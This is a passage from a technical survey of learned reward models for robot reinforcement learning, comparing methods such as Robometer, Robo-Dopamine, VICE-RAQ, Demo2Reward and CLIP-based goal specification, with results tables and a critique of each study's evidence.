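They measured the effect of the synthetic failures by training the smaller model without them. The table gives the mean absolute error in grades on test videos whose original task descriptions did not appear in training.

| Training data | All test videos | RoboArena videos only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
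| Without clipped or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The synthetic failures cut the error by about 40% over the whole test set but made almost no difference on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that failures from one platform are not enough and that the synthetic ones supply the missing variety. That is plausible, but all the failures in the rest of the test set are clipped or relabelled successes, so a model trained on such videos has an obvious advantage there. The natural failures are all in RoboArena, and all three versions of the model had trained on other RoboArena rollouts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much synthetic failures help with natural ones on other robots.

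The experiments on a physical robot are more direct evidence. A WidowX arm started with a policy that rarely succeeded at either of two tasks, then practised for 6,000 steps with each reward. The success rates come from 20 trials.

| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
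| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's training data included thousands of examples with WidowX arms, but neither task in these settings. RoboReward clearly worked better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but on the monkey task it produced only about two-thirds as much improvement as human rewards did.

### Robometer and learning from comparisons

Natural failures are hard to label. The usual label of $t/T$ makes no sense for a robot that knocks a half-open drawer shut, so a person would have to grade the attempt frame by frame. It is much easier to judge that a rollout that ends with the drawer open is better than the failed one.

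*Robometer* uses this kind of comparison. One network, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, has three outputs. It estimates progress at each frame, the probability that the task is complete at each frame, and which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{preference}}$$

The preference loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the better video. If $p$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.22, and if $p$ is 0.3, the loss is 1.20. A failed rollout needs no progress labels because it can contribute to training through this loss. The three outputs share a network, so learning to tell a failed rollout from a successful one can also improve the progress scores. To get a reward, a user needs to supply only one video.

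Other comparisons pair videos of different tasks, or a successful video with a rewound version of it. Each video is reduced to eight frames, so the network can't use length as a clue. The training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people, simulations and many failed attempts.

The developers tested the model on 976 videos from three institutions, which included three embodiments absent from the training data. They also trained versions without some of the ingredients.

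| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons but no failed rollouts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The paper's text gives the best tau as 0.66, but two of its tables give 0.64. Value-order correlation hardly changes, but the ranking of good and bad rollouts improves greatly. The comparisons produce most of this improvement, even without failed rollouts. Failed rollouts mattered more in a smaller experiment on the simulated LIBERO benchmark, where they raised tau from 0.74 to 0.92. They may have helped so much because they came from the same simulator as the test.

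When the developers trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its tau was 0.55, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more data. Robometer also needs general pretraining. When the developers replaced Qwen3-VL with a larger version of ReWiND's network and trained it on the full dataset, tau fell to 0.01. Training on robot failures therefore seems to build on a general model's knowledge, and can't replace it.

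In a trial on a physical robot arm, a policy that started at 20% success reached 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward, and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, its success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Robometer also determined when an attempt had succeeded and when to move to the next stage, so people only had to reset the scene. According to the developers, RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. Luo and colleagues later showed that a policy can exploit Robometer's score as well.

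The same progress scores can flag failures without any policy training. In the developers' test on 100 rollouts of seven tasks, Robometer averaged an F1 score of 0.81, RoboReward 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. The F1 score balances missed failures against false alarms. The developers expect Robometer to miss rare kinds of failure and those that depend on things a camera can't detect, such as how firmly the gripper holds an object. Because it uses only a sample of the frames, it can also miss an important event early in a long task.

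### Robo-Dopamine and judging changes

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, ask their model a more local question: is the later of two views nearer the goal than the earlier one, and by how much? The model receives the instruction, pictures of the start and the goal, and a "before" and an "after" view, usually from several cameras. It returns a number they call a hop. If $p$ is the true progress before and $q$ the true progress after, the correct hop is

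$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q-p}{1-p} & \text{if } q \ge p \\[2ex] \dfrac{q-p}{p} & \text{if } q < p \end{cases}$$

A forward hop is measured as a fraction of the remaining distance, and a backward hop as a fraction of the distance already covered. If a robot's progress score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the hop is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the hop is −0.1/0.4, or −0.25. Because of this scaling, a chain of predicted hops can never take the score below 0 or above 1.

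Small errors can still build up along the chain. Tan and colleagues therefore average three estimates: one from the chain, one from comparing the current view with the start, and one from comparing it with the goal. On three tasks with a physical robot, using only one of these estimates lowered policy success by 15 to 22.5 percentage points.

The model was trained on 35 million pairs of views from about 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and human video. People marked the important moments in each successful video, and every stage between two marked moments counts as equal progress, however long it took. Like ReWiND, the model learns about setbacks from successes in reverse, since its negative hops come from pairs in which the "after" view is from earlier in the video.

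Tan and colleagues also identify a problem with rewarding the change in progress, as VIP does. If $\Phi_t$ is the progress score at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is below 1, the total discounted reward is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t(\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t - \Phi_0$$

The right-hand side grows with every step the robot spends at high progress. A robot that has to insert a peg might therefore do well by holding it just above the hole, especially if trying to insert it risks a drop. To avoid this, the researchers use the reward

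$$r_t = b_t + \gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

where $b_t$ is a bonus of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The discounted sum of the other two terms is always $-\Phi_0$, whatever the robot does, so progress can guide the search without changing which policy is best. With the plain difference as the reward, average success on the three tasks was 41.3%, compared with 85.0%. The guarantee has a gap, though, because the robot gets the bonus whenever the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. If the model mistakes a failure for a completed task, the robot gets the bonus anyway.

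Over eight tasks on a physical robot, policies trained with Robo-Dopamine's reward averaged 95.2% success after about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. Policies rewarded only for success averaged 68.0%. In simulation, the final success rates were almost equal (81.0% and 79.9%), but policies learned faster with Robo-Dopamine's reward.

These results depended on adapting the reward model to each new task with one human demonstration. Without this step, average success on the three tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, because the model sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalised good ones. The lower figure is better evidence of whether one fixed model can score many goals.

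### What synthetic failures leave out

Liang and colleagues object that a model can learn to reject artificial failures and still accept real ones, because each way of making them teaches it to recognise only one kind of failure. If a video of a robot moving a cup is rewound, the cup returns smoothly to where it started, whereas a dropped cup falls, rolls and perhaps spills. Clipped videos show attempts that stopped early, but not attempts in which the robot finished and did something wrong. Changing the instruction teaches a model to check which task the robot did, which may not be enough for it to notice an error in one detail.

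The point about instructions is a little too strong for RoboReward, since the pepper in the pot, paired with an instruction about the shelf, shows the right object in the wrong place. ReWiND's results also show that artificial failures can help with real mistakes, but the transfer is incomplete. In tests by Liang and colleagues, a version of Robo-Dopamine detected fewer than half of the cases in which a robot lost progress, even though its training included a great many reversed pairs.

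### The case for collecting bad behaviour

Tian and colleagues think the solution is to collect and share many more real failures. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL (with GPT-5) on RoboArena rollouts and measured how often the models ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as a human evaluator. Random guessing would score 0.5. The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, but between 0.52 and 0.62 on tasks that required a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard.

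In an example from the researchers' own laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards. The attempt looked like progress because the hands reached the lid, lifted it and moved it towards the table.

None of these models had trained on a large set of natural robot failures, which fits the researchers' explanation. But the researchers did not test a model that had, such as RoboReward, so tool use may be harder to judge for other reasons. They also scored each rollout by adding up its rewards over time, which favours attempts that make progress early and may explain some of the disagreement with people.

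In a more direct second experiment, they gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt and measured the change in accuracy. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding images from real failed attempts raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pushing and placing. The images were not enough for pouring and tool use, but adding a reward for each frame of the failed attempt raised accuracy on those tasks by about 10%. GVL generated these rewards. The researchers sampled ten sets for each pair of rollouts and kept one that agreed with the human preference.

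Real failures therefore contain information that GPT-5 could not get from a description. However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment did not test whether failures at one task help a model judge another. The improvement also came from prompting alone, which is a reason to collect failures but does not necessarily mean that a reward model has to train on them.

Tian and colleagues consider several objections. One is that general models have already seen plenty of accidents in internet videos. They reply that those videos seldom show robots and come without human judgements of what the robot should have done differently. Another is that cameras miss forces and touch. This is true, but people judged the same rollouts well without that information. A third is that models could report their uncertainty, but measuring how often a model wrongly reports success still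 requires failures to test it on.

Robots already fail constantly during testing and debugging, and the simplest change would be to keep the recordings of those failures instead of discarding them. Supporters of this view do not ask laboratories to cause many accidents on purpose.

### A large collection of failures

In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a collection of this kind in simulation. They ran a general robot policy, π0.5, on 85 tasks and kept all 124,354 rollouts, including 85,969 failures. For 29,500 of them, the labels also record what went wrong and when, which requirement remained unmet, and whether the robot recovered. There are 36 types of failure, such as losing a grip or handling the wrong object. Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed the labels, and people checked some of them. Gemini's labels agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, compared with 92.5%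 agreement between two people.

Progress in these labels depends on completed steps, so it can fall if the robot undoes one. Suppose opening a microwave has two phases of two steps each. A robot that has completed the first phase and one step of the second has a progress of 0.75. If it then undoes that step, its progress drops to 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used it to improve policies for five simulated tasks. The policies initially succeeded 38.0% of the time. Training with the simulator's own success signal raised this to 40.8%, and a learned reward for progress and success raised it to 40.0%. When the learned reward also included penalties for the predicted types of failure, success rose to 50.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from penalising specific types of failure, which a single progress score doesn't identify.

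On new rollouts of the simulated tasks, the model's average error in estimating progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.096, compared with 0.254 for RoboReward 4B and 0.341 for Robometer. This comparison favours the new model because it had trained on the same tasks and the same definition of progress. The objection to synthetic failures also applies here, though less strongly, because the failures come from one policy in two simulators, and a different policy or a physical robot may fail in other ways.

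The experiments with fewer training tasks are more informative about new goals. A model trained on ten tasks had an error of 0.120 on those ten and 0.176 over all fifty. If every task counts equally, its error on the other forty was about 0.19. Spreading the same amount of data over all fifty tasks lowered the overall error to 0.126 but raised the error on the original ten to 0.139. Adding the other forty tasks while keeping the amount of data per task about the same lowered the error on the original ten from 0.120 to 0.109, so data from other tasks slightly improved the model on the original ones.

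## The view that each task needs its own reward model

When Zhao and colleagues spread a fixed amount of data over fifty tasks instead of ten, their reward model became less accurate on the original ten. Sceptics about general reward models would expect this. If a robot only has to open one drawer, accuracy on tasks with mugs and towels doesn't help it, and a model fitted to that drawer may be more accurate.

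The argument is that a reward needs to be right only on the states its policy will visit. A model can be badly wrong about a picture of the arm wrapped around a table leg, and this does no harm if the policy never puts the arm there. With a single goal, what matters is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[\,|\hat R(s) - R(s)|\,\big]$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned reward, $R$ is the true one and $d^\pi$ describes how often the policy $\pi$ visits each state. One drawer in front of one camera produces a narrow range of images, which a small network can learn from few examples. A general model has to cope with far more. Lee and colleagues found that current general models have uneven gaps across robots and scenes, and that even small reward errors can affect how much a policy improves. Their own RoboReward still fell short of human rewards.

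However, $d^\pi$ depends on the reward, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including images the model wrongly scores highly. A model fitted once to a single task can therefore fail in the same way as a general one, and the best-known single-task methods keep refitting the reward as the policy changes.

### VICE: the policy supplies the failures

The simplest reward for a single task is a classifier. A user collects pictures of success and failure, and a network learns to output the probability $p$ that a picture shows success. The robot's reward is $\log p$, the same form that TOPReward uses.

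*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) gives an example of how this goes wrong. A robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. After training, the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, but the object was not on the marker. The policy had found an unusual arm movement that none of the failure pictures covered. To prevent this, the user would have to supply failure pictures beforehand from everywhere the robot could go.

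Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, get the failure examples from the policy instead. In their method, VICE, the user supplies only examples of success. The policy trains against the current classifier for a while, and then the classifier trains to separate the user's examples from the states the policy has visited, which all count as failures. These two steps repeat. If the policy finds an odd arm movement, images of it become failures in the next round and their score drops.

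The policy's real successes count as failures too, which seems like a flaw. But pictures like them also appear among the user's examples. If the classifier sees equally many pictures from each side, its ideal output is

$$\frac{p_+(s)}{p_+(s) + p_-(s)}$$

where $p_+$ is how common a picture is among the user's examples and $p_-$ is how common it is among the policy's. A success that is equally common in both gets 0.5. The peculiar movement never appears among the examples, so it gets 0.

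VICE also takes account of the policy's actions. Its classifier has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

and the reward is $f$ rather than $D$. Suppose $\exp f$ is 0.3 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.3, so $D$ is 0.5. If the policy later takes that action with probability 0.9, $D$ falls to 0.25 with no change in $f$. The classifier can therefore adjust to a policy that succeeds more often without lowering the reward for success.

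Fu and colleagues tested VICE only in simulation. In a pushing task, the final distance to the target was 0.09 with VICE and 0.25 with a fixed classifier. But VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 examples of success for each task, which is a lot to collect for an everyday task such as putting away a book.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring pictures

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) cut this to 80 images in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. Every few hundred steps, the robot shows the user one of its camera images and asks whether it shows success.

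Singh and colleagues choose such questions by picking the image with the highest success probability since the last question. They found that a common alternative, picking the image the classifier is least sure about, didn't work very well. If three images score 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1, the robot asks about the first. The policy is trained to get high scores, so a mistake at 0.95 is much more likely to misdirect its training than a mistake at 0.1. Successes are also rarer than failures, and high-scoring images are the most likely to show new successes.

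The full method, VICE-RAQ, combines these questions with VICE. If the answer is "yes", it adds the image to the examples of success. A "no" changes nothing, because VICE already treats all the robot's images as failures. VICE-RAQ can also learn from old experience, whereas the original VICE needed fresh attempts from the current policy and would have taken millions of steps. To make the reward rise more gradually, VICE-RAQ trains the classifier on blends of success and failure images. For example, a blend of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7.

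They tested it on a physical robot arm whose policy received only camera images. The percentages are success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Practice | VICE-RAQ | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

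The user labelled at most 0.4% of the robot's steps. The fixed classifier failed every time, so updating the reward clearly mattered. The table is weaker evidence on whether the questions or VICE contributed more. Singh and colleagues repeated each simulated experiment five times, and results with only the questions or only VICE varied a lot between runs.

The book task also shows an advantage of using several example pictures instead of a single goal image. The shelf had several empty slots, and the pictures showed books in different ones. The robot learned to use whichever slot was nearest, whereas a single goal image would have limited it to one.

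Singh and colleagues acknowledge that about 50 questions per task is still a burden and that nothing learned on one task helps with the next, so a second task needs another 80 pictures.

### Starting from five pictures

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, had already tried to share learning between tasks. They still produce a separate classifier for each task, but train its starting point on many others. Given five pictures of success, the classifier's weights change from $\theta$ to

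$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the classification error on the five pictures and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. During training, a program takes such a step for a known task, tests the new classifier on other successes and failures of that task, and adjusts $\theta$ so that the step would have worked better. For arranging objects, there were 122 training tasks with about 25 successes and 45 failures each. The arm was in a random position in every picture, so the network could learn to ignore it. The user supplies no failures for a new task.

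The new classifiers worked better than distances between images. In a simulated task where the robot had to bend a rope into a given shape, the median error was 0.27 with the classifiers, compared with 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.16 with a reward based on the rope's true position. In a navigation task, the agent reached the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials with the classifiers, compared with 44% with the better of two image distances. A physical robot also arranged objects not seen in training more successfully with this method, though the classifier often made errors when other unfamiliar objects were in the scene.

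But the classifier stays fixed once it has adapted, so a policy can still exploit it. In most of the rope tasks with poor results, the classifier gave the policy high scores while the rope had the wrong shape. Xie and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier on such failures, as VICE does.

### Demo2Reward: fitting the prompt to the task

A general vision-language model is now an obvious starting point for the same strategy. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) present Demo2Reward, which uses a few demonstrations to rewrite such a model's prompt without changing its weights.

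In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, and the general-purpose open model Qwen3-VL-8B judged at every step whether the task was complete. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. On clips from demonstrations, the model judged the task complete in 5.3% of unfinished moments but only 0.6% of finished ones. At those rates, an unfinished attempt would earn more on average than a finished one.

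Demo2Reward corrects the prompt before the policy starts training:

1. A person provides a few demonstrations and marks when the task is complete. The simulated tasks used three demonstrations and the physical one used ten.
2. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end one frame later each time. A 100-frame demonstration gives 100 clips, each with a label for whether the task is complete in its last frame.
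3. A second vision-language model receives the current prompt, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips it got wrong. It then writes a new prompt.
4. The original model judges the clips with the new prompt, which replaces the old one if it scores better. The search runs for 100 rounds.

The score is

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. A perfect prompt scores 1.01. One that accepts every finished clip but also 2% of unfinished ones scores 0.99, which is less than the 1.00 for always answering "no". This severity fits Lin and colleagues' finding that false rewards do more damage than missed ones. It also means the search can get stuck on a prompt that rejects everything, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times and keep the best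 result.

The final prompt for the nut task describes the nut as a grey circular object and the peg as a red cylinder. It requires the nut to rest fully on the peg in the last frame, with no visible gap. The table gives the share of clips that the model accepted on this task and three others.

| Task | Unfinished clips, before | Unfinished clips, after | Finished clips, before | Finished clips, after |
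|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Move a can to its place | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

Gumbsch and colleagues emphasise false positives, which were clearly the problem with the can. But with the stick, the original prompt rejected everything, so the policy had no reward to learn from. With the square nut, the new prompt removed a few false positives but lost most of the true positives.

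The zeros are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the search used these same clips to choose the prompt. All the clips come from successful demonstrations, so an "unfinished" clip shows a robot on its way to success. None shows a robot dropping the nut or picking up the wrong object, and a policy in training may do both.

Even so, policies learned much better with the new prompts. On four simulated Meta-World tasks, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% over the original prompt, and on one of them it did almost as well as the true reward. It also raised success on the can and square-nut tasks. When a physical robot had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as a hand-written reward, and its success rate was 20% higher than the original prompt's after about 100 attempts. This test was fairly easy, because the robot started with the lid in its gripper and only had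 to move the gripper to the right position to succeed.

The Meta-World experiments compared Demo2Reward directly with broader reward models. Policies trained with RoboReward or RoboCLIP had essentially no success, and those trained with GVL succeeded only some of the time on some of the tasks. GVL also received a demonstration, so having one doesn't by itself explain Demo2Reward's advantage. RoboReward was at a disadvantage because it learned mostly from videos of physical robots but had to score simulated ones.

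Some of the prompts are strange. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because it looks red to the model. Two alternative prompts for closing a box require the robot to lift the box off the table, which isn't part of the task, yet policies trained with them reached similar success rates. This fits the argument for task-specific rewards, since a prompt only has to separate the images that one robot produces in one scene. For the same reason, a prompt may stop working when the scene changes. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that this could happen with a different camera view or other visual conditions.

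### When the right score depends on the policy

Some scores are specific by definition. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents RECAP, a method for improving a general robot policy with its own experience. As in VIP, the reward is −1 for every step and 0 on reaching the goal, but a failed attempt also ends with a large penalty. A value function $V^\pi(o_t)$ estimates the total future reward if policy $\pi$ continues from image $o_t$.

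This total depends on which policy finishes the task, so the same image and goal can have different correct values. Suppose a drawer is half open, each step has a reward of −1, and the penalty for failure is 100. A poorly trained policy needs 20 more steps and fails half the time, so the value is −20 − 50, or −70. After more training, the policy needs 10 steps and fails one time in ten, so the value is −10 − 10, or −20.

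RECAP uses the value function to decide which recorded actions were better than expected. It calculates the advantage of an action from the next $N$ steps:

$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V^\pi(o_{t+N}) - V^\pi(o_t)$$

If the value rises from −70 to −50 over five steps, the advantage is −5 − 50 + 70, or 15. The policy then trains on all the data, with each action labelled by whether its advantage was above a threshold. If the value function were outdated, almost everything an improved policy did could look better than expected, and the labels would no longer identify its best actions. Amin and colleagues therefore refit the value function after each round of data collection. They start from the original pretrained version each time, which they found helped avoid drift.

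RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. People also corrected the robot during some attempts, so the value function accounts for only part of the improvement.

RECAP gives less support for a separate model per task than its refitting for each task suggests. Its value function is a single network that takes the instruction as input and was pretrained on many tasks and robots. It needs refitting for each task largely because the policy has changed. A progress score doesn't need refitting for this reason, because a half-open drawer is half open whichever policy opens it the rest of the way. Liang and colleagues make a similar distinction between models that predict failure. Those that use a policy's internal activations need refitting for every policy, but those that use only observations of the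 robot can work for several.

### What a new task costs and what it gains

With VICE-RAQ, a hundred tasks would take 8,000 pictures of success and, at the rates above, between 2,500 and 7,500 answers from a person. Demo2Reward would need about 300 labelled demonstrations if three were enough for each task, plus a thousand prompt searches. Fine-tuning a general model on each task also takes time. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 8 hours on one workstation graphics card, or about 33 days for a hundred tasks. The labour and computing time are modest for a factory robot that will do the same job for a year, but add up quickly for a household robot that gets new instructions every day.

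Xu and colleagues also provide the most detailed evidence on the benefits of the extra work. Their method, FLORA, learns a reward for one task from five demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects, and a language model writes a short program that turns their positions into a progress score. An optimiser then tunes the numbers in the program.

The main comparison on a physical robot was with ReWiND, trained on its usual broad data and on demonstrations of the new task. After 20 minutes of practice with FLORA's reward, the robot opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 trials of each task. With ReWiND's reward, it succeeded in 8 box trials and 5 peg trials after 20 minutes, and in all 20 of each after 40 minutes. On a harder task, unscrewing a light bulb, the robot succeeded in 9 of 20 trials after an hour with FLORA's reward and in none with ReWiND's.

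One reward for a kind of task can cover many versions of it. Xu and colleagues reused FLORA's reward without changes when they moved the original box, turned the camera by nearly 45 degrees or substituted two new boxes. Policies trained with it for 30 minutes succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 trials, compared with 0 to 10 for ReWiND.

However, both models had learned from demonstrations of the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a task-specific model. Much of FLORA's advantage seems to come from using a program. In simulation, its ranking of rollouts had a correlation of 0.80 with the true ranking, compared with 0.53 for ReWiND. When a neural network trained on the same tracked points replaced the program, the correlation fell to 0.60. The network followed the order of frames in successful attempts almost perfectly (0.99) but was worse at recognising failures. Training a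 network for one task therefore doesn't make it exact if the training data contains only successes. The experiments also left out RoboReward and Robometer, whose training data included failures.

The original experiments on the older methods did not compare them with a general reward model. They compared VICE, VICE-RAQ and few-shot goal inference with fixed classifiers, distances between images, or rewards that used the simulator's true state. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with earlier stages of its own training and with other ways of using its value function, but not with a general reward model in that role. The VICE-RAQ results are strong evidence for updating a reward while the policy trains, but an engineer could update a general model too, as PROGRESSOR does with its push-back.

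## Whether one model can serve several types of goal

Someone with a household robot might want to specify one task with a typed instruction, another with a photograph of the result and a third with a demonstration. A reward model that covers many tasks may still accept only one of these goal types. To support several, researchers have tried training a separate network for each type, placing all goals in one embedding space, and giving pictures and text to a single vision-language model.

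### Hand signs, speech and sheet music

In *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards and colleagues wanted people to be able to state goals in forms that look nothing like the agent's surroundings. One agent walks through a maze with green, blue and yellow rooms. Its goal is either a picture of a hand signing the first letter of a colour or a spoken command to go to the room of that colour. Another agent plays piano notes, and its goal is a song, given as a guitar recording or sheet music. The network receives sounds as spectrograms, which are pictures of how strong each frequency is over time, so every goal is an image.

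The reward model has two encoders with the same design but separate weights. One encodes the agent's state $s$ and the other encodes the goal $g$, and the reward is the dot product of the results:

$$R(s, g) = \Phi(s) \cdot \Psi(g)$$

For training, a program draws two matching pairs, such as a picture of the blue room with the sign for B and a picture of the green room with the sign for G. If these are $(s_1, g_1)$ and $(s_2, g_2)$, the loss is

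$$\max\big(0,\, R(s_2, g_1) - R(s_1, g_1) + 1\big) + \max\big(0,\, R(s_1, g_2) - R(s_1, g_1) + 1\big)$$

Each term is zero when the matching pair scores at least 1 more than the mismatched one. Suppose the matching pair scores 3.0 and the mismatched pairs score 2.5 and 1.0. The first term is 2.5 − 3.0 + 1, or 0.5. The second is 1.0 − 3.0 + 1, or −1.0, which counts as 0. The loss is therefore 0.5, and training widens the gap between the matching pair's score and that of the first mismatched pair.

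Edwards and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 pairs that were not in the training data, checking whether each state scored highest with its own goal. They call the share of correct matches goal retrieval accuracy.

| Goal type | Goal retrieval accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hand sign | 0.980 | 0.342 |
| Spoken command | 0.986 | 0.342 |
| Guitar recording | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| Sheet music | 0.888 | 0.002 |

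The lower numbers are better evidence about new goals. The maze's three room colours were all in the training data, so an "unseen" goal there is a new picture of a known colour. The spoken commands varied even less, since they were pitch-shifted copies of one recording per colour. An unseen song is a new combination of familiar notes, and random choice finds the right one about once in 500 tries.

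Good retrieval didn't guarantee a useful reward. The maze agent learned to reach both test rooms and stay there when given spoken commands, but with hand signs it learned to do this only for the green room and not the blue one, even though retrieval accuracy was 0.98. A map of the rewards showed that the hand-sign model also gave moderate rewards in the hallways. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps whatever the agent did, so it could keep collecting reward without entering the room. Edwards and colleagues suggest this may explain the failure and propose adding random states to the training data. The retrieval test could not have revealed this problem because it used only states that matched some goal.

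Edwards and colleagues had to train a new network for each goal type because each state encoder is trained together with one goal encoder. For the maze, they therefore trained one state encoder for hand signs and another for speech. The training does not make embeddings from one pair of encoders comparable with those from the other.

### One embedding space for every goal type

Suppose instead that a photograph of an open drawer, a sketch of one and the words "open drawer" all had nearby embeddings. The reward could then be

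$$R(s, g) = \text{sim}\big(\phi(s),\, \psi_k(g)\big)$$

where $\psi_k$ is the encoder for goal type $k$ and sim measures similarity. To add speech, an engineer would train a speech encoder to put each command near the matching pictures. The state encoder $\phi$ and the rest of the reward would stay as they are. CLIP already has encoders for pictures and text, and a sketch can go through the picture encoder. RoboCLIP uses the same idea with a network that embeds videos and sentences together.

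The embeddings of the photograph and the sentence have to match quite closely for this to work. Suppose the photograph is at (0.8, 0.6) and the sentence is at (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.96. A camera image of a fully open drawer is also at (0.8, 0.6), and one of a half-open drawer is at (0.6, 0.8). With the photograph as the goal, the open drawer scores 1.00 and the half-open drawer scores 0.96. Using the sentence instead swaps these scores, so the half-open drawer is rated closer to success even though the two goals have almost the same embedding.

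### Photographs, drawings and text

Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) compared several goal types directly in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* They used three existing networks, including CLIP, without further training. The six tasks, such as opening a microwave and turning a knob, were set in a simulated kitchen, and the images came from successful and failed attempts.

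Instead of comparing the current image with the goal directly, their best method for pictures compares two changes:

$$\cos\big(\psi(s_t) - \psi(s_0),\; \psi(g) - \psi(g_0)\big)$$

Here $s_0$ is the robot's first image, $s_t$ is its current image, $g$ shows the goal, and $g_0$ shows the same kind of object before the goal is reached. To ask for an open microwave, the user supplies a picture of a closed microwave ($g_0$) and a picture of an open one ($g$).

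Comparing changes helps when the goal pictures were taken somewhere else. Suppose the user's pictures of a closed and an open microwave are at (5, 1) and (5, 3) in the embedding space, a change of (0, 2). The robot's view starts at (1, 1) and is now at (1, 2), a change of (0, 1). The two kitchens' embeddings are far apart, but the changes point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. However, cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, so the robot gets the maximum score even though its change is only half as large as the one in the user's pictures.

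To test each goal type, Cui and colleagues ranked the kitchen images by similarity to the goal and counted how many of the top 25 showed the goal achieved. The table gives the results for CLIP.

| Goal type | Choosing among images of one task | Choosing among images of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Photographs from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |
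| Text | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Random choice would give 11.4% in the first column, so the text did no better than chance. Internet photographs did much better than chance, even in the harder test, where their score was about 14 times the chance rate. This is some of the most direct evidence that a picture from a different scene can define a goal, although the robot was in a simulator.

The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. In the easier test, internet photographs scored 92.0% for the microwave but 13.3% for one of the knobs. Drawings scored 98% for the left cabinet door and 0% for the right one. Six tasks are enough to show clearly that same-kitchen pictures did better than text, but the gap between photographs and drawings is less certain.

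Text may also have failed partly because the CLIP model was too small. In later experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues, a CLIP reward based on a sentence trained a humanoid to kneel only with the largest of four models. They used a different task and simulator, so their result doesn't establish that a larger CLIP would have worked here.

A model that accepts text goals can also give a worse reward for picture goals. One test used real videos of people opening things, with a frame from one clip as the goal. Among images of one type of object, CLIP scored 47.1%, while the other two networks, which had trained on photographs and can't take text, scored about 90%.

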